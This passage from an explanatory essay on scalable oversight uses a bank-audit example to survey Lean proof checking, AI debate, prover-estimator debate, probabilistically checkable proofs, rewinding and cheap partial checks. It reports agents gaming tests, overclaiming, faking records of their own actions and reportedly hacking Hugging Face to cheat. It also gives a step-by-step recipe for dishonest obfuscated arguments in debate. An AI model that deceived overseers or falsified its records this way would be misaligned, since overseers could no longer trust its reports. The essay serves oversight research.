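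That protection covers only what the code proves. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result. Even so, a summary that described the manuscript as "accompanied by a Lean proof" would be accurate but would mislead most readers.

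A reviewer can settle such questions by reading the formal statement, compiling the code, and running the comparison and the kernels. As of November 12, nobody had done this systematically for the OpenAI collection, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

Checking a large proof can also require an expensive computer. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof in 11 days. When Buzzard tried to compile it, his machine quickly ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Someone without such a machine has to rely on other people's results. But those people are repeating a fixed procedure, so it's much easier to confirm their results than to confirm that an AI read an audit carefully.

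### What a proof about software covers

Programmers can use the same method to prove that software has certain properties. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and the company Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work built on *fuzz tests*, which run a library on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A test covers only the inputs tried, whereas these proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes.

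OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. No reviewer could have read that much proof code, and none needed to, because a computer checked it. The report also says that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat.

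EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the guarantees. Claude proved that programs built from 239 fuzz tests finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, but most phones and servers have other processors, which run different machine code. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that the tests never use.

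A program can also give the wrong answer without crashing. A library for reading financial data could turn $40 million into $4 million and still satisfy everything that Claude proved. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines *logic bugs* as violations of the implicit rules for how software should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

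Proofs can rule out logic bugs too, if someone has written down what the program should do. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published standard. But many programs have no such standard. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that even the programming language Python has no precise written definition. In practice, the behavior of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, defines the language.

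Andrews and Zhang had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean, test the copies against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and prove theorems about them. A second agent then reviewed each function. The work was useful and produced 418 bug reports. But the theorems apply to CPython only if the copies are accurate, and the evidence for that comes from the tests and an AI reviewer that can miss things.

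Programmers can sometimes close this gap with another proof. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a model of some blockchain software, followed by a second proof that the real code was equivalent to the model.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop describing software as "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. The Ethereum Foundation investigated a claim that SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, was formally verified. The announcement's final section listed several of the developers' assumptions, including that SP1's memory was consistent and that some lookup tables were correct. A reviewer who saw only "formally verified" in a summary would have to trust the summarizer to have mentioned any such assumptions.

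### Figures, judgements and goals

A proof checker wouldn't have caught the bank's decisive error. It could check every calculation in the audit, but the audit system took the $4 million in passage 640 from the loan contract rather than calculating it. A formal version of the audit would therefore have to include that figure as an assumption. The checker would correctly confirm that the recommendation follows from the figure, even though the figure is false.

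Formalizing the audit could still help by separating its assumptions from its conclusions. The loan officer could then check only the assumptions against their sources and leave the calculations to the kernel. But an audit of 1,000 passages might have several hundred assumptions, and the decisive error could be in any of them. Scientific papers pose the same problem, since a kernel can check the statistics but not whether the researchers measured what they reported.

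Judgements of importance are hard to formalize for a different reason. Suppose the audit accurately reports that a customer is suing the company. The bank could refuse to lend whenever a claim exceeds $10 million, and a program could apply that rule perfectly. But someone would still have to decide whether the rule is sensible and whether this lawsuit is an exception. Keles makes a similar point about user interfaces, which he compares to car seats. There are guidelines and preferences for both, but no formula for a correct one.

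The hardest properties to prove are those that nobody has formally defined. To prove that its next model isn't covertly pursuing a goal of its own, a company would first need a formal definition of what that means for a neural network, and no accepted definition exists. The company could prove narrower claims, such as that the software controlling the model's network access follows its written rules, but someone would still have to judge how much those claims contribute to safety.

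Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the evidence supports their argument. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case, because mathematicians had agreed on what it meant for more than a century before anyone proved it.

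## Can a reviewer check a few steps of a long argument and trust the rest?

Lean's kernel could check 17 million lines because no line needed a person's judgement. The bank's audit needs judgement throughout, for example on whether a contract clause makes a debt due this year, and a loan officer can't make 1,000 such judgements in an hour. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to structure long pieces of work so that a person can judge only a few steps and still draw a conclusion about the rest.

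### Summaries of summaries

The simplest arrangement is to summarize summaries, as Wu and colleagues did with novels. Their model typically condensed 10 to 13 summaries into one, and repeated this until a single summary covered the whole book. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten, so a person could judge any one step by reading a few pages.

If the bank's summarizer worked in groups of ten, it would turn 1,000 passages into 100 short summaries, those into ten, and those into one. Suppose it finds in passages 631 to 640 that the loan contract lists the debts as $40 million. The warning must then be included at each of three levels of summary. If each level includes it with probability 0.9, it reaches the officer with probability 0.9³, or 0.73. An audit ten times as long would add only one more level and lower this to 0.66. For 95 percent of warnings to get through three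 levels, each level would have to include more than 98 percent of those it receives.

Wu and colleagues saw losses of this kind. People rated summaries of whole books significantly lower than summaries at any individual step, because the final summary contained errors from every level. The people judging a step compared the summary only with its input text, so they could not notice mistakes from lower levels. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". A higher-level summary that repeated this mistake would still have been faithful to the text it summarized.

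A fixed probability of 0.9 is also too high for facts that look unimportant on their own. Wu and colleagues give the example of small hints of love or resentment that are each too minor for a chapter summary but together form a main theme of the book. In an audit, 30 slightly late payments in 30 different passages might show that the company is running out of cash, but a summarizer that sees ten passages at a time could reasonably leave out every one.

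The officer can trace a statement in the final summary back through the levels to its source. But the bank's audit involves 111 summarizing steps, and checking them all means reading all 1,000 passages. Following one path from the final summary down to the audit means checking only three steps, but only one of the 100 paths leads to passage 640, and the officer needs some way to choose it.

### Two AIs and one disputed step

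Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which an opponent chooses which step to check. Two AIs see the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and the other AI loses. Each AI can attack the other's argument at its weakest point, so the judge follows a single line of dispute and never sees most of the argument.

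One of their examples is a proof thousands of pages long, in an area of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice claims that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about one inference simple enough for the judge to check. Because Alice said this was the *first* mistake, she can't move on to another step if she loses the point.

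The two sides can also narrow a dispute by halving it. Suppose one AI misstates the total of 1,000 figures. When the other AI objects, the first has to give a subtotal for each half. At least one subtotal must also be wrong, so the other AI picks that half, and they repeat the process. After ten rounds only one figure is left, and the judge looks it up. A million figures would take 20 rounds.

Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides of a debate play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. This class includes finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

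They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw six pixels of each image, and it was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two AI debaters then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time when its opponent had to commit to a digit in advance, and 74.4 percent when it didn't.

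Debate would suit the error in passage 640 if the critic had found it. The critic would quote the loan contract, and the officer would open it and settle the matter in minutes. The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but a critic has to notice a lie before refuting it. The officer therefore still relies on how many of the errors the critic catches.

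Irving and colleagues want the two debaters to be equally strong, because a stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. They suggest using the same model for both sides. That evens their strength, but two copies of one model will probably miss many of the same errors, as repeated reviews by one model did in Song's experiment. Irving and colleagues also worry about the judges, since people tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion.

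### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated in front of human judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes these experiments as small-scale and mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a dishonest debater could make a vague statement and later claim it meant whatever was convenient. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which didn't know how the dispute had developed after that point.

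They found no remedy for one tactic, the *obfuscated argument*, which is a long argument for a false conclusion that contains only a few flawed steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are flawed. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that at least one must be.

Their example is RSA-2048, a huge number formed by multiplying two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater would have to make progress on factoring the number to know which. The dishonest debater can then keep dividing each range into smaller ones. A judge who checks one small range will almost certainly find no factor in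 it, just as the dishonest debater said.

The honest debater also has an argument, a proof that the quick test works. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof must contain a mistake somewhere, but that it's impossible to say where. The judge now has two complicated arguments, each with an opponent who insists it contains a flaw but can't point to one. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, but so is almost every step the judge checks in the dishonest one.

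Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest side could explain that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. But the physics debates had no such clue. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them already had about 30 claims each when less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident in a claim to side with the honest debater.

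A dishonest debater doesn't need to know much to use this tactic. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50 percent likely to be true if it's wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough to support your answer if people accept it.
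3. Argue that this claim is true and that your answer follows from it.
4. Repeat many times.

The debater ends up either defending something true or holding a collection of plausible false claims that make it easy to argue for almost anything. Because the debater never checks the claims, questioning the debater won't reveal which are false.

A judge can be nearly sure of each step in a long argument and still have little reason to trust its conclusion. Suppose the conclusion requires all 1,000 steps to be right, and each step has an independent 99.9 percent chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is only about 37 percent. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, the judge would need to be about 99.995 percent sure of each step.

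Obfuscated arguments are the hardest form of the decisive-error problem. The bank's summarizer can protect the officer by including "640" and a few words about the contract. But with an obfuscated argument, even an honest and capable summarizer that detects that the conclusion is false can't point to the passage where the argument fails. It can only warn that there is an error somewhere, and the officer can't tell whether the warning is a false alarm.

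Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only when random checks would reveal that it was wrong. Random checks can do this if the argument is small enough for them to find a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to overturn the conclusion. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments like these.

### An opponent who only has to give odds

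One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, but this gives up most of the savings. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a different solution. One AI, the *prover*, makes the argument. The other, the *estimator*, doesn't have to find the flaw and only says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

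1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. The prover earns a small reward, which is larger on average the more probability the estimator gives to the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the claim. If this differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
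4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 for that subclaim, with higher stakes each round.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probability.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 75 percent chance of being true and the main claim no chance. To gain from this, the prover has to find a subclaim whose probability is badly wrong. It will probably pick a true one, where the estimator is off by 25 percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about six points. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that neither side can find, whereas in ordinary debate the critic would lose for failing to find it.

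The main theorem has two parts. First, a truthful prover who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is *stable* in a sense explained below, earns an average of at least:

R = 1/ρ^(d+1)

Here *d* is the number of times the debate splits a claim, and ρ measures how unstable the argument is. Second, for any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to about *R* times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that is right 60 percent of the time would get an average reward of at most about 0.6*R*. This limit holds even if the argument is unstable, so the estimator doesn't have to assume that the prover's argument is stable.

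The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the bound includes a factor of 8^q, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the prover can't split a claim into many parts at once. The theorem also proves only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof constructs one using the right answers, which nobody has in practice, so developers would have to hope that training finds one.

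### When one wrong step changes everything

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. A step is *ρ-stable* if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are arranged.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. The conclusion follows the majority, so it would change only if a quarter of the supporting studies were wrong. Here ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If a conclusion instead needs every one of *q* subclaims to be true, ρ is *q*.

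An audit that supports a loan only if all 1,000 passages are right is therefore as unstable as an argument of its size can be. The rewards for honest and dishonest provers would differ by about one part in 1,000. The bank would get roughly the same difference by opening one random passage per debate, so it would need about 1,000 debates before it could expect to see a useful difference. The new protocol helps most when no single error would overturn the conclusion.

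An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. The paper had been public for about a year when three researchers found and corrected the error, and they then joined as authors. Because errors can go unnoticed for that long, a proof on paper gives weaker assurance than one that a computer has checked.

Researchers disagree about how much the corrected result settles. Barnes and Christiano asked how a judge could distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are just as long and delicate. The protocol doesn't distinguish them, because it gives little reward to either. A judge could always have avoided obfuscation by rejecting every argument that might contain it, so the original problem is arguably still unsolved.

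This view seems a little harsh, because rejecting every long argument would also discourage sound ones, while the new protocol rewards stable ones. How useful the protocol is depends on how often an honest AI can find a stable argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open. They suggest that machine-checked proofs could handle the mathematical parts of an argument, which are often unstable. The debaters in the physics experiments might have found some stable arguments by relying on several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain.

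The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, because the protocol is meant to train AIs to answer correctly. An officer deciding one loan would learn little from the score of a single debate.

### Spreading an error across the whole proof

Random checks can easily miss a single error in a long argument because the error sits in one place. Computer scientists developed a way around this problem in the 1990s, called *probabilistically checkable proofs*. The author writes the proof in a special code that spreads any error across nearly the whole text, so a reader can detect it by checking a few random places.

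Suppose an author has to submit 1,000 figures. Exactly one polynomial curve of degree 999 or less passes through all of them. The author submits the height of this curve at a million points, using arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. Two different curves of this kind can meet at no more than 999 points, just as two different straight lines can cross at most once. Changing just one of the original figures therefore changes at least 99.9 percent of the million values, and a reader who compared one random value with the correct one would almost certainly notice. The same check on the plain list of 1,000 figures would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding the change.

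The reader can check whether the submitted values obey the rules of the calculation without having the correct values to compare them with. The author expresses the rule that connects each step to the next as an equation between curves. If one step breaks the rule, the equation fails at almost every point, so the reader tests it at a few random points. The reader also has to test that the values lie close to a genuine curve, because a dishonest author could submit numbers that don't come from one.

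Ordinary prose has no such property. Changing $40 million to $4 million in passage 640 leaves the other 999 passages unchanged. Encoding the finished audit wouldn't help, because the result would be a valid encoding of a false report. The method needs exact rules to check work against, and no exact rule determines what a loan contract means.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (*How to Avoid Debate*, 2026) try to extend these methods to tasks that depend on an outside source, such as a database or a person's judgement. They model the source as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions. In one of their protocols, an AI encodes all its questions to the oracle as one curve and all the answers as another. The reviewer sends the oracle a random point on the first curve and compares the oracle's answer with the matching point on the second. If the AI misreported even one answer, this single question will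 almost certainly reveal it.

For this to work, the oracle has to behave like a fairly simple polynomial and answer at points that match no real question. A loan officer can say whether passage 640 agrees with the contract, but a random point on the curve doesn't correspond to any passage. A database is more promising, because a standard encoding turns it into an oracle of this kind. The bank could in principle encode its payment records this way, but someone it trusts would have to do the encoding, since each encoded value can depend on every record.

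### One AI and forty random questions

Chen and colleagues also have protocols for human judgement, but these need a different assumption. They cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient protocol with a single AI can work for every calculation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every answer the oracle gives, a reviewer has to check them all, which is very close to a mathematical statement of the bank's problem.

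Chen and colleagues therefore consider only *robust* calculations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Their fastest protocol for these has three steps:

1. The AI writes out every question it would put to a person, with the answer it expects. It sends the reviewer a short digital fingerprint of the list, so that it can't change the list later without the reviewer noticing.
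2. The AI proves by cryptographic methods that its conclusion follows from the list.
3. The reviewer picks 2/ε entries at random, puts those questions to a person and compares the answers.

If at most a fraction ε of the answers on the list are wrong, the conclusion is right anyway. If more are wrong, the chance that the reviewer misses all of them is at most:

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) < e⁻² ≈ 14 percent

Doubling the number of questions would reduce this to less than 2 percent. If errors in 5 percent of the answers wouldn't change the bank's decision, the officer would need to check only 40 answers, whether the list had 1,000 entries or a million. This method doesn't need a second AI, let alone an honest one, which is a large advantage over debate.

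But a decisive error is one that changes the decision by itself. If one wrong answer in 1,000 can do that, ε has to be below 0.001, and the formula calls for more than 2,000 checks, which is more than the number of passages. The paper's introduction describes a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. The question "Is every passage correct?" is not robust, because one bad passage changes the answer, so the protocol would save no work compared with reading the contract.

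Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several experts each question and taking the majority answer. Majority voting protects against occasional human mistakes but not against an AI that chooses which answers to falsify. If the bank consulted five experts about each of 1,000 passages, the AI would have to list 5,000 expected answers. It could still hide the error in passage 640 by misreporting three of the five answers about that passage, or 0.06 percent of the total. The bank would do better to base its decision on many independent signs of financial health, so that no single figure could reverse it. Chen and colleagues leave open how many realistic tasks are robust and how to model redundancy formally.

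The protocol also requires a written procedure for getting from the human answers to the conclusion. A bank that scores loans with a formula has such a procedure, but a loan officer who judges the report as a whole doesn't.

### Questioning an AI that can't remember

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make the same assumption of robustness but replace the cryptography with a simpler method, rewinding. A reviewer who controls the computer that an AI runs on can save the AI's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. Restoring the state removes any trace of the earlier question, so the AI can't adjust its answers to fit what the reviewer has already asked. Police question suspects in separate rooms for a similar reason.

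They tested the protocol with a digit classifier like the one in the debate experiment. The calculation queried the classifier on many random six-pixel views of an image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a particular digit. The largest case took about 67 million queries. The reviewer's program typically made about 76 queries, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result.

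So few questions were enough because the votes were lopsided. By the same reasoning as the formula above, 76 random checks give that level of certainty only if the result would stay the same even if about 30 percent of the votes changed. The experiment therefore shows that the method is efficient when a result is very robust, but it doesn't show that real decisions are that robust. For calculations involving fewer than about seven million questions, checking also took longer than doing the whole calculation, and in the largest cases the AI's side took about 60 times as long as the calculation. That could still be worthwhile if each question needs an expert's time.

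Both papers make a strong assumption about the human judge. Guan and colleagues define an oracle as a fixed function, whose answer to a question doesn't depend on earlier questions. The digit classifier fits this definition, but a loan officer may judge the same clause differently when tired or after seeing ten acceptable clauses. The protocols also treat the oracle's answers as true. If experts consistently misread a type of contract, an AI that predicts their answers perfectly will pass the check with a false conclusion.

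Rewinding also fails if the AI can record the earlier questions somewhere the reviewer doesn't restore, such as in a file, a message or an outside service. The reviewer would have to cut off access to all such places during questioning, which is much easier for a model that only produces text than for an agent working inside a company's systems.

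## How much can cheap partial checks establish?

A bank that can't meet the conditions of these protocols can still have its loan officer do some checking after reading the summary. A *partial check* inspects only part of the work, or only one property of it. Suppose the officer has an extra half hour for each report. A full read covers 1,000 passages in ten hours, so in half an hour the officer can compare about 50 passages with their sources.

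### Fifty passages at random

Like the smaller sample of citations described earlier, 50 random passages are much better at revealing a widespread flaw than a single error. They would include passage 640 only 5 percent of the time. But if the report had 20 errors in scattered passages, the sample would miss each one with probability 0.95, so the chance of including at least one would be about:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent

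If all 50 passages are sound, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 6 percent of the report's passages are faulty. But the report could still contain dozens of faulty passages, and a single one could lead the bank into a bad loan.

Finding decisive errors by sampling also takes a lot of time. A summarizer that catches 70 percent of them misses three faulty reports in every 100. Reading all 100 reports in full would take 1,000 hours and catch 2.4 of those three on average, because the officer notices 80 percent of errors. Reading 50 random passages from each report would take 50 hours in total and catch an average of 0.12. Either way, the bank spends about 417 hours for each error it catches.

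Checking work that the AI hasn't flagged is more useful when many errors add up. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags likely mistakes in US food-assistance payments. When staff reviewed only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions met the target if the AI detected 60 percent of detectable errors, and 21 did if it detected all of them. When staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 and 27 jurisdictions met the target, so the result depended less on how many errors the AI detected. But those agencies only need to reduce their total errors, while the bank needs to find a particular one.

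### Passages where errors are likelier

The officer can do better by first reading the passages where errors are most likely. Suppose the bank's records show that 40 percent of past decisive errors were in figures copied from loan contracts, and the report has about 50 such figures. By spending the same half hour on those figures, the officer would have a 40 percent chance of covering the error, eight times the chance with random passages.

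Errors in AI work seem to cluster. Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of the fault in each of their 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 42 percent of runs, an agent first went wrong by making a bad decision despite having adequate information, and in 26 percent, by making something up, such as a fact or a check. In the 88 runs that people had also labelled, the median fault entered 18 percent of the way through. In 37 of these runs, the fault came before the step that people had marked as decisive, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

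A reviewer with little time should therefore check an agent's early plans and assumptions as well as the steps just before its answer. But a study of failed runs can't show how often early steps look just as doubtful in successful runs.

The document itself can also contain clues to where its errors are. When Lijo allowed his AI reviewer only one lookup per brief, it caught 32 percent of the planted errors and checked the faulty line about twice as often as a random lookup would have. With three lookups it caught 48 percent, and with nine it caught all of them, so the first lookup added far more than any later one. The easiest errors to catch were figures copied from another company in the same brief, presumably because the same number appeared twice.

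A single well-chosen lookup can be the best use of time. With errors in 5 percent of briefs, Lijo estimates that one lookup would have saved about four minutes per brief compared with either a full check or none, counting the damage from missed errors. The reviewer almost always checked everything or nothing when it was free to decide.

A record of past errors is also incomplete, because it includes only the errors that someone found. If no officer had ever opened a loan contract, the next officer to follow the record would look elsewhere. The audit system's developers may also use the record to fix the system's common mistakes, and more of the remaining errors would then be in other places. It makes sense to choose a few of the 50 passages at random, so that the bank has some chance of finding errors where the record shows none.

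### When the summarizer picks the passages

An officer who doesn't know where to look could ask an AI for the passages it considers most suspect. Such rankings are informative. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an AI verifier accepted 14,274 claims about heart disease, and an expert review covered 100 of them. The review found errors in three of the 11 claims that a second AI judge had disputed, but in only two of the 89 chosen at random.

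Anyone checking those claims should start with the disputed ones. But few claims were disputed, and the paper estimates that 3.2 percent of all accepted claims were wrong, which implies that the disputed claims contained only about a third of the errors. That share is very uncertain because the numbers are small.

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseCheck*, ranked comments from reviews of scientific papers by how likely they were to misstate the paper. GPT-5.5 read each paper in full and rated a mistaken comment as more suspect than a sound one 63 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the field, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their own system did about as well at half the cost, but neither was reliable enough to justify ignoring the comments it rated as safe.

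A summarizer can also rank passages by its own confidence. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested this with four AI models on six kinds of financial paperwork. Without confidence ratings, people had to review everything. When the models had to cite sources and state their confidence, people could review 49 percent of the items and usually keep the remaining errors below 1 percent, though a 1 percent error rate would still allow ten errors in a report of 1,000 items. But when the models summarized long documents, their confidence was barely better than chance at telling right from wrong (AUROC 0.52).

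A ranking from the summarizer itself can also miss the same errors that the summarizer missed earlier. Suppose its list of 50 suspect passages includes 73 percent of all decisive errors, but the summarizer had already reported 70 percent as warnings. The list adds only 3 of the remaining 30 percentage points, so it covers one in ten of the errors that the summarizer missed. If the summarizer misread the loan contract and rated passage 640 as sound, it will probably leave that passage off the list.

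A list can also make the officer less careful elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automated systems can lead people to overlook problems the systems don't flag. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers did so 79.7 and 19.8 percent of the time. The officer should therefore choose and read passages before looking at the summarizer's list.

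### From the recommendation back to the contract

An error is decisive only if it changes the decision, so the officer can also start from the recommendation and work backwards. Suppose the audit recommends the loan because the company has $12 million in cash and unpaid customer bills, against $4 million of debts due within the year. That is a ratio of 3, and the bank requires at least 1.5. The officer could make four checks:

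1. Recompute the ratio. Twelve divided by four is three, so the report passes.
2. Check the totals and units. The report uses the same wrong figure throughout, so its debt table adds up to $4 million and it passes again.
3. Compare the debt with a figure from elsewhere. The company's bank statements show that it paid $2.4 million in interest on the loan last year. That would be an absurd 60 percent of $4 million, but a normal 6 percent of $40 million.
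4. Follow the figure to its source. The ratio uses the debt figure from passage 640, which cites the loan contract, and the contract puts the debts at $40 million. The true ratio is 0.3, so the bank shouldn't lend.

The first two checks miss the error because they use only the report's own numbers. The third shows that something is wrong, and the fourth identifies the error. The four checks might take a quarter of an hour in total. If the recommendation depends on 15 figures, the officer has to trace only those 15, however long the report is.

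Recomputing has the same weakness when used to check research papers. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) covers 110 papers from leading journals. Independent teams using the original data and code reproduced the published results 85 percent of the time. They also found coding errors in about 25 percent of the papers, such as large numbers of duplicated observations. Even if every paper that failed to reproduce had such an error, about one paper in ten reproduced despite containing one.

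Writing the analysis again from scratch exposes more than rerunning the same code. In 23 cases, a team rebuilt the analysis in different software, and they found major differences in three papers and minor ones in ten. But this kind of checking is slow. The teams spent an average of 13 working days per paper, including tests of whether the results held up under other reasonable methods. Not all of the coding errors affected a paper's conclusions.

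### An error that passes every test

Suppose instead that the $4 million is correct, but the company has guaranteed a $36 million loan to a sister company that is about to default. The guarantee appears nowhere in the audit. The ratio is right, the totals agree, and every figure matches its source. The interest payments look normal because the sister company pays its own. Working back from the recommendation doesn't lead to the guarantee, because nothing in the report depends on it. To find it, the officer has to ask a question the report doesn't prompt, such as whether the company has guaranteed anyone else's debts.

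Software tests have a similar limit, because they cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines 893 runs in which a coding agent changed a program and then passed a test of its own choosing. In about half of the runs, the agent chose the file or module that also contained the researchers' hidden tests. In those runs, 28 percent of its changes still failed the hidden tests, compared with 40 percent when it had run only a script of its own.

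Stricter tests catch some of these failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project that built harder test suites and rejected 19.71 percent of the code changes that had passed before. The top score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) adds that larger test suites and comparisons with a trusted version of the program find different faults, so using both can be worthwhile. But a difference from the trusted version isn't always a mistake, so someone has to decide what the program was supposed to do.

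A check aimed at a specific risk is far more useful than a generic one. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people tested for a risk specific to the task in 40 of the 71 cases with a silent defect. They fixed the defect in 26 of those 40 cases, but in only two of the other 31. More skilled programmers may have chosen better checks, so the checks may not explain the whole gap. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program ignored capital letters, ran that test, and found that the program failed.

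Checking whether a result looks plausible can catch errors that no planned test covers. Ahuja had several layers of automatic checks on his own calculations, and all of them passed even though one of his answer keys was wrong. Two AI models were losing marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. He found the error only because a result seemed implausible.

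This method works best on errors that produce surprising results. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (2025) found that people were almost 20 percent more likely to detect a coding error when it led to an unexpected result. An officer who already thinks well of the company has little reason to question a debt of $4 million, but would probably check a debt of $400 million.

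### Checking what the summarizer did

The officer can also check what the summarizer did. The bank can compare any claim that it read every passage and source with a log of the files it opened. If the summary quotes the loan contract, the bank can search the contract for those words. A program can run both checks on every report with very little computation.

Ahuja ran such a search on AI summaries of long financial documents and found about 93 percent of the cited passages in their supposed sources. The search can also miss passages that are there. His first version searched converted copies of the documents, and 20 percent of the apparent failures were conversion errors.

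These checks expose false statements about the review, as FaithDetector does for agents' reports on their own work. They can't show that the summarizer understood what it read. A log records that the text of the contract reached the model, but it would be identical whether the summarizer compared the amounts or noticed only that the contract names the right company. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, even the agents that had opened every file missed 32.4 percent of the planted defects. An accurate quotation of "$4 million" from passage 640 doesn't show that the summarizer understood the passage either.

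If the bank requires a record of every comparison, it should ask for the exact words and page number from each source. Otherwise the summarizer could write only "agrees with the loan contract" for each passage without opening a contract, and most of those entries would be true because most passages are sound.

If the summarizer then invented one entry in ten, a random sample of 50 would include at least one invented entry 99.5 percent of the time. Random sampling works well here because routine fabrication affects many entries. An accurate entry for passage 640 would also put the contract's $40 million next to the report's $4 million, and a simple program could flag the mismatch.

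The log has to come from a system the summarizer can't alter. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* cites METR's account of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence that the agents had faked records of their own actions.

### Independence from the summarizer

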